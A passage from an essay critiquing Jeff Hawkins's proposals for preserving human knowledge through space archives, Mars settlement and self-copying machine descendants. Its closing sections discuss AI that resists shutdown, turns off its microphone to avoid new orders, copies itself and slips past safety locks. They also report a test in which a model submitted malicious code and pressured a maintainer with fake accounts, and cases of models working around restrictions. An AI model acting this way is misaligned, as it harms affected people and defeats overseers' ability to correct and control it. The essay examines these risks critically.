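Hawkins replies that this fear depends on several unlikely assumptions. The aliens would have to be able to travel between stars, be willing to spend perhaps thousands of years on the trip, and need something they could get only here. They would also have to be unable to detect life on Earth without our help, and willing to harm us. He adds that any species that survived long enough to cross the galaxy must have overcome its own aggression and false beliefs. He compares people who oppose METI to first-time entrepreneurs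 who keep their idea secret because they fear someone will steal it, when they would be lucky if anyone cared.

Astronomers expect to study the atmospheres of Earth-like planets around other stars, so a more advanced species could probably tell that Earth has life. But it might not know that Earth has technology, and a rival could interest it more than a planet with only algae.

His other points are weaker. Aliens could do harm without needing anything from Earth, as in his own example of accidental infection. A long journey is less of an obstacle if they send machines, which Hawkins thinks could travel between the stars. A species that has learned to live peacefully with itself may not be peaceful toward others. His comparison to entrepreneurs leaves out the stakes, since someone whose idea is stolen can start another company but humanity can't recover from extinction. Critics of METI also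 argue that nobody can predict what aliens would do, which makes it hard to justify confidence either way.

Hawkins wants the signal for a time when humans are gone, but people have to launch it while they are still here. It would start working at once, and its builders would bear any risk of attracting aliens. That risk would grow slowly. In the first century, light from a single ring of Sun blockers would reach roughly 30 stars, going by Arnold's star counts. Aliens 100 light-years away couldn't see it for a century, and they would need at least another century to get here.

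Hawkins calls METI (messaging extraterrestrial intelligence) the most important thing we can do to discover intelligent life in the galaxy. But the benefit he describes comes from designing a signal, because astronomers then know what to look for. Arnold produced such a design in 2005 without launching anything.

### Wiki Earth

Distant astronomers could infer from sun blockers that someone had lived here, but could learn very little about who. Hawkins cares more about preserving knowledge, and he expects nearly every document, film and recording on Earth to disappear within about a million years. So he proposes putting a copy of something like Wikipedia on satellites orbiting the Sun.

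The satellites would receive automatic updates until society began to fail, and nobody could erase the data already stored. Using several satellites in different orbits would protect against the loss of any one. Their electronics would stop working soon after humanity disappeared, so a future species would have to travel to a satellite, bring it home and extract the data. Hawkins thinks the archive could last for tens or even hundreds of millions of years.

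Space is a good place for an archive. Lacki notes that it has no weather, so the main hazards are radiation and occasional impacts, and relics there could last millions of years. But the next intelligent species on Earth might not appear for 50 million years, and asteroids near Earth usually keep their orbits for a million years at most. A more stable orbit, like those near Venus, would suit the archive better.

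Storing the data is harder. Ordinary flash memory loses its contents within years or decades without power, so each satellite would have to write its updates onto something permanent, and Hawkins doesn't say what. One option is quartz glass, in which researchers at the University of Southampton have used lasers to write data as tiny structures that should last far longer than any chip. In 2018, before Hawkins's book came out, the Arch Mission Foundation put a quartz disc holding Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels in the Tesla car that SpaceX launched into orbit around the Sun. That archive is very small, and nobody can update it.

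The foundation has also sent libraries to the Moon. The first was aboard Israel's Beresheet lander when it crashed in 2019. The second landed in 2024 and contains 30 million pages, including Wikipedia, according to the foundation's co-founder, Nova Spivack. These libraries are fixed copies, so they cannot record anything that happens after launch, including the end of humanity.

Even a perfectly preserved text may be unreadable. For centuries scholars could not read Egyptian hieroglyphs, even though they were human like the writers, until the Rosetta Stone gave them the same text in Greek. Whoever found Hawkins's archive would need to recover the data, work out how it encodes letters and pictures, and then learn a language with no living speakers. To help with this, the top layers of the first lunar library held tiny images of pages that a finder could read with a microscope, including instructions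 for decoding the digital layers underneath.

Hawkins is most confident that someone would find the archive. If an earlier species on Earth had left satellites around the solar system, he writes, "we would have discovered them by now and already brought them back to Earth". Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011) reach nearly the opposite conclusion in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*. They consider alien probes 1 to 10 metres across, about the size of an ordinary satellite, and argue that most would have escaped notice.

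Their method starts with even odds that a region contains such an object. If astronomers then search a fraction f of the region closely enough to detect one and find nothing, the probability that the region is empty rises to 1 / (2 − f). For the Moon, they put f at no more than half, so the probability is at most about two-thirds. For the asteroid belt and beyond, f is a thousandth or less, so the probability stays very close to one half. The even starting odds are arbitrary, but the searches are incomplete whatever the starting odds. *Prior Indigenous Technological Species* (2017) suggests that such artefacts, if found, might come from an earlier species in our own solar system, perhaps even from Earth.

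Builders who wanted an archive to be found could make it shiny. Lacki calculates that the Rubin Observatory's sky survey could detect a flat mirror 10 cm on a side, as far from Earth as the Sun is, when it reflected sunlight toward Earth. The chance of that at any given moment is about 5 in a million, and a rapidly spinning mirror would need an area of about 30 square metres to be detected. An archive with many large mirrors would be easier to find but could still be missed.

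Anyone who could find and fetch these satellites would already know a lot of physics and engineering, so they might learn less from Wikipedia's science than Hawkins hopes. But they couldn't work out human history, languages or art for themselves, or what went wrong.

### Is it worth the money?

Hawkins expects people to object that this money would do more good for people alive now. He replies that every government, business and household has to choose between short-term and long-term needs, and that "not investing in the long term guarantees future failure". He also repeats that making such a plan would benefit the living.

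His first answer doesn't fit an estate plan very well, because long-term investments such as asteroid defence can prevent failure, while an archive is useful only after failure. If human knowledge is so valuable, that is also a reason to spend the money on keeping humans alive, since they would preserve and add to it. The benefits to the living are plausible, but Hawkins offers no evidence for them, and people could probably get much of the benefit just by discussing the plan.

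How much this matters depends on the cost, which Hawkins never estimates. Arch Mission's libraries got to space as small extras on other people's missions, and a few archive satellites would compete for money mainly with other space projects. It is hard to object to that spending on behalf of the poor without also objecting to most space science. The objection would be stronger against thousands of planet-sized discs, each using at least as much steel as the world produces in a year.

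## Should intelligent machines carry human knowledge onward?

An archive can't repair or copy itself, so even a good one eventually becomes unreadable. In chapter 16, Hawkins looks for ways to leave knowledge with beings who can maintain it. People could settle Mars, edit their own genes, or build intelligent machines that leave the solar system and keep going without humans. He thinks the machines might be the surest option and also the hardest.

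### Settling Mars and editing genes

A colony on Mars could survive an asteroid strike or a nuclear war on Earth. But Mars has almost no atmosphere, so a broken window could kill a family, and its soil is poisonous. Hawkins thinks that if people in space suits had to build a self-sufficient colony, the deaths and expense would be more than anyone would accept. Robots could do the work instead, since they would run on sunlight and need no air or food. They would have to solve unexpected problems themselves, because waiting for instructions from Earth would slow them down too much. He thinks engineers could build such robots within several decades if people made it a priority.

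Hawkins expects settlers on Mars to fight over territory, act on false beliefs and probably invent new ways to destroy themselves, because they would still have an old brain. He imagines ten million people living there when Earth starts to become uninhabitable and billions more want to join them.

Even flawed people are safer on two planets than on one. If each planet's population had a 10 percent chance of destroying itself in a given century, and the two risks were independent, the chance of losing both in the same century would be 1 percent. The possibility of war between the planets would make the risks less independent, and a settlement on Mars would help only once it could survive without supplies from Earth.

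People probably won't get much farther than Mars. Four stars lie within five light-years, and a trip to one would take about a decade at half the speed of light, or tens of thousands of years with today's technology. Hawkins predicts that humans won't travel between stars in the next fifty years, and he wouldn't be surprised if they never did.

Gene editing might change what people can endure. Hawkins supposes that settlers' bodies start to fail after ten years in low gravity, and that editing their DNA would fix this. He also imagines edits that make people less aggressive, or that let them survive being frozen, as some fish do, and thaw at another star. He argues that a blanket ban on such edits would also be a choice, because it would favour the genes people happen to have now. The settlers' genes would slowly change anyway. The MIT Press Reader's *Will Life on Mars Require a Genetic Rewrite?*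 describes similar thinking in Christopher Mason's laboratory, which studies how spaceflight affects the human genome.

Making people less aggressive would address only half of the psychology that Hawkins blames for the danger, because a calmer person can still hold false beliefs. He insists that nobody should be forced to accept editing, but this is hard to reconcile with his examples. Parents would edit their children, who can't consent. People already on Mars might demand edits from new arrivals, who would have little choice if they were fleeing a dying Earth.

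### Machine descendants

As his last option, Hawkins wants machines that are as intelligent as people but don't depend on them, and that share human knowledge but not human genes. These machine descendants would continue if humanity died out or fell into a dark age.

One goal of intelligent machines would be to preserve knowledge by copying it. Hawkins compares the neocortex to a library that copies its own books, because people teach each other what they know, so no single death destroys much. Machines could continue this after people were gone. They could also take human knowledge to other stars, whereas an archive orbiting the Sun would stay there until someone came to get it.

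The machines' other goal would be to learn more. Hawkins expects machines with more memory, faster thinking and new kinds of sensors to be better scientists than people, and hopes they might find out how the universe began. Travel matters because he thinks fast thinking alone produces little new knowledge. In chapter 11 he points out that no brain could have worked out which planets orbit other stars without a telescope and years of observations. But news of a discovery 1,000 light-years away would take at least 1,000 years to reach people on Earth.

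The biggest obstacle is building replacement machines. Hawkins imagines a handful of machines reaching a new solar system after thousands of years and finding mostly barren planets, and one with single-celled life. Two machines have worn out, and the others want to replace them and send a new group to another star. If their brains use silicon chips, they need a chip factory and everything that supplies it. Hawkins concedes that this might be infeasible. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that in the next hundred years nobody would build a factory that could build new factories, even on Earth.

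The machines could carry spare chips and make only the heavier parts locally, but the chips would eventually run out. Hawkins himself suggests finding a design that can reproduce using common elements, as living things do, but nobody knows how to build an intelligent machine like that.

### Is knowledge worth more than genes?

Hawkins says people could reasonably choose to forget about preserving human knowledge and enjoy life on Earth while it lasts. But he thinks spreading knowledge is a worthier goal than spreading genes.

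Hawkins argues that genes are just molecules that replicate. The ones that replicate best become common, but which ones those are depends on the environment, so evolution has no direction. Knowledge, however, does progress in a direction. People once had no theory of gravity, then they had Newton's, and then Einstein's, which includes Newton's and also works under unusual conditions. Nobody who understood Einstein's theory would go back. Some questions can also be settled, such as the size of the Earth, which early explorers didn't know and we do. A future driven by genes, he says, has only short-term goals, such as staying healthy, having children and enjoying life.

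But a direction doesn't make something valuable. Disorder in the universe also increases in one direction, and nobody thinks we should speed it up. Having questions left to answer doesn't make something valuable either, and if the machines ever answered them all, they would have nothing left to learn and would lose the purpose that was supposed to last.

The direction is also less secure than the gravity example suggests. Einstein's theory will always explain more than Newton's, but people can forget both. Hawkins fears a new dark age and wants archives because knowledge can be lost.

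A bigger problem is that he judges genes and knowledge by different standards. Earlier in the chapter he says that people try to wipe out the poliovirus and save an endangered wildflower, but that neither is better from the universe's perspective. He concludes that the only desirable future is the one we desire. By that standard, neither genes nor knowledge has value of its own. And if knowledge is valuable because we want it, then children, friends or a pleasant life should be valuable for the same reason.

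In his notes on the book, Joel Deerwester (2024) expected most readers to recoil from the choice between knowledge and genes, as he had, though he wasn't yet sure he disagreed with Hawkins. He loves his wife and children, and Hawkins would connect that love to genes. Evolution may well explain it, but people don't love their children for the sake of their genes. Adoptive parents, for example, love children who don't have their genes.

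Hawkins says that he isn't prescribing anything, and that people can look after Earth while also spending something on preserving knowledge. This is much easier to accept, because knowledge then only has to be worth some effort. He is less relaxed in the book's introduction, where he writes of embracing our intelligence or being driven by our biological past: "We may not be able to do both." (The line also appears in Goodreads' *A Thousand Brains Quotes*.)

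### Would anyone be there to value it?

It is hard to see what would be good about a perfect encyclopedia drifting through space forever after every conscious being has died. By Hawkins's definition, its contents wouldn't count as knowledge, because no brain would hold them. Machines that only copied files would have the same problem.

Fridman asked whether the machines would be just a database with a really good model of the world. "No, no, they're conscious, just like us," Hawkins replied. In chapter 9, he explains that he thinks being aware means continually forming memories of your recent thoughts and experiences and being able to replay them. On this view, any machine that learned a model of the world and could remember and recall the model's past states would be conscious.

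Many philosophers would answer that this explains how a machine could report its experiences, but not why it would have any. Hawkins puts the burden of proof on them, though he admits that he can't explain why pain hurts. If he is wrong about consciousness, his machines could spread knowledge throughout the galaxy without experiencing anything.

Hawkins also thinks that machines without fears or emotions wouldn't care if someone scrapped them, and that people would have no moral obligation to keep them running. It is odd to call such a machine a worthy descendant of humanity and also think that destroying it would do it no wrong. It is also unclear whether the machine could enjoy a discovery. Fridman suspects that aliens already have better science than ours, and would rather send them recorded human experiences of suffering, happiness and love to replay.

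Hawkins told Fridman that he doesn't want humanity to die out. But he said that if the two of them were the last people on Earth, he would feel better knowing that machines had left the planet with what humans had learned.

### What would the machines want?

If the neocortex is like a map, with no goals of its own, a machine with only an equivalent of the neocortex would have no reason to leave Earth. Hawkins accepts in chapter 10 that designers have to give machines goals, saying that nobody wants to send construction robots to Mars and find them lying in the sun all day charging their batteries. Machine descendants would need to want to explore, repair and copy themselves, and keep human knowledge intact. Even their curiosity would have to come from an equivalent of the old brain, which Hawkins wants to leave behind.

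Hawkins describes human motivation as a conversation between the old brain and the neocortex. The old brain is hungry, and the neocortex suggests two places to find food, one of them across a field where tigers live. The old brain rejects that plan because of the tigers. Engineers could try to copy this by building a learning system that proposes plans and another component that approves or rejects them.

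Writing the judge is an unsolved problem, even for someone who accepts everything Hawkins says about the neocortex. If the judge understands the world as well as the learning system does, it needs motives of its own, which raises the same problem again. If it is simple, it has to judge plans that it doesn't understand. For example, the machines might need a lubricant for a mill that makes parts for a new machine. A simple judge has no concept of a lubricant, so it has to learn that the mill is good because it leads to a new machine, and then that the lubricant is good because it keeps the mill running.

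The judge's basic rule might not match what the designers wanted. If the rule rewarded the number of copies of human knowledge, the judge would approve of turning a whole planet into copies, including the one with single-celled life. If it rewarded surprise as a substitute for curiosity, the judge would approve of watching random static forever.

Even with a good rule, a machine can learn values that diverge from it. Evolution, for example, favoured brains that spread genes, yet it produced Hawkins, who would rather spread knowledge and writes about how to thwart his old brain.

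Hawkins thinks machines will protect or copy themselves only if people go to great lengths to make them do so. But almost any goal gives a machine some reason to do both. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee. If it detects its owner coming to ask for tea instead, it can predict that hearing the request would stop it from fetching the coffee, so it turns off its microphone, even though nobody programmed it to avoid new orders. It would also avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off, and it might copy itself as a backup. A robot whose goal was to fetch coffee unless told otherwise would be safer for its owner, but engineers don't know how to install a goal like that reliably.

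Simple safety locks wouldn't be enough. Engineers could add code that blocks unauthorised copying, which would help while the machine was still learning. But a machine that wanted more copies, and was much cleverer than the code, would look for a way around it, so the lock would be dependable only if the machine wanted it to work.

Hawkins asks in chapter 11 why anyone would design a machine that accepts one request and ignores all later ones. He compares it to a self-driving car that won't let you change your destination. But nobody designed the coffee robot to be disobedient. He also doubts that a machine could control enough of the world's communications, factories and transport to stop people from intervening. This doubt is more reasonable for a machine on Earth than for machine descendants, which would be light-years away from anyone who could intervene.

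Some people compare humanity facing intelligent machines to indigenous peoples destroyed by better-armed invaders. Hawkins replies that greed and a desire for dominance drove the invaders, and that diseases, which have no intelligence, killed more people than the invaders did. He concludes that self-replication is much more dangerous than intelligence, and he told Fridman, "don't ever, ever create a self replicating system". Yet the machine descendants he describes would have to copy themselves. He admits that this will scare people, and reassures them that most intelligent machines won't be able to do it.

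Copying also allows evolution. Suppose the machines travel ten light-years at a time, each trip takes 10,000 years, and they build a new generation at every stop. Reaching a star 50,000 light-years away would take 5,000 trips and 50 million years. If each generation had a 1 in 1,000 chance of permanently changing its goals, about 0.7 percent of such journeys would end with the original goals intact. Machines whose changes made them copy themselves faster would become the most common. Hawkins calls this part of the chapter "Leaving Darwin's Orbit", but natural selection could still shape the machines. Checking each copy carefully would help, as long as it protected their goals as well as their knowledge.

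AI agents have already done things their developers didn't intend. The UK AI Security Institute describes one case in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026). During a test in July, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and made fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. When the institute replayed the scenario, the model attacked no less often after being told that its target was a real, unrelated person, even though it often said, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful.

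This fits Hawkins's view that knowledge and motives are separate, because the model could recognise the harm and still cause it, but it challenges his belief that harmful motives appear only when people deliberately create them. The test ran with the model's cybersecurity safeguards off, and according to the institute no harm resulted. Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested. That month, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions on real websites. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping, which is behaviour that would defeat a safety lock. Anthropic called the impact minimal.

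### Do the machines need a brain-like design?

Hawkins could reply that these models aren't the kind of machine he has in mind. In 2021 he wrote that nothing people called AI was intelligent, and that robots able to settle Mars would need an artificial neocortex. These robots would have to learn continuously, learn by moving around, and store what they learned in maplike structures that record where things are relative to each other. He expected truly intelligent machines to arrive this century, probably within two to three decades.

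AI has since advanced a great deal without an artificial neocortex. In October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The company published the proof and a computer-checkable version in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. The claim that advanced reasoning requires a brain-like design is now hard to defend.

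Mathematics is also where Hawkins expected machines to do best. Mathematicians mostly think and write, so he thought machines might solve some problems a million times faster than people. Making computer chips is different, because experts need years of practice to learn the subtle ways the process goes wrong. Building a chip factory on an unfamiliar planet would be harder still, and an AI's mathematical proof is weak evidence that the AI could build one.

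Hawkins never thought engineers had to copy the brain in every detail. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he pointed out that the Wright brothers learned to steer by watching birds twist their wings, and that aeroplanes still use the same principle even though they have no feathers. Numenta was already applying what it had learned about the brain to ordinary neural networks. Most neurons in the brain are inactive at any moment, and Hawkins said imitating this had made some networks 10 to 100 times faster.

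Engineers might build machine descendants sooner if they don't have to fully understand the neocortex first. But Hawkins told Fridman that he wasn't worried about the machines' motives because he understood how they would work. He can't claim the same understanding of models whose behaviour comes from training and sometimes surprises the companies that made them.

### Other plans for machine successors

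The roboticist Hans Moravec described intelligent machines as humanity's children before Hawkins did, in *Mind Children* (1988), and was content for them to take over from people. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of machine learning, discussed AI succession on the Dwarkesh Podcast and thinks it is inevitable. Like Hawkins, he thinks machines need to learn from experience, and he considers language models a dead end. Daniel Faggella interviewed Hawkins for a series on *The Trajectory* about "worthy successors", meaning intelligences that deserve to steer the future after humans.

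Hawkins's proposal is milder, because his machines would leave while people stayed on Earth for as long as they could. This partly answers the objection that nobody has the right to replace humanity on everyone else's behalf, since a few machines heading for another star wouldn't replace anyone. But if the machines kept copying themselves across the galaxy, they could affect other intelligent species that had no say in the decision.

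A 2024 proposal to send extraterrestrials a language model would avoid that risk. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about 1.1 trillion bits. Sending it would take about 350 years at 100 bits per second, or 13 days at a million bits per second. Unlike a copy of Wikipedia, it could answer the recipients' questions. They would have to build a computer to run it, and they might not be able to tell which answers were made up. But it wouldn't need a factory on a distant planet or any desire to copy itself. Its main disadvantage is that someone would have to be listening when it arrived.
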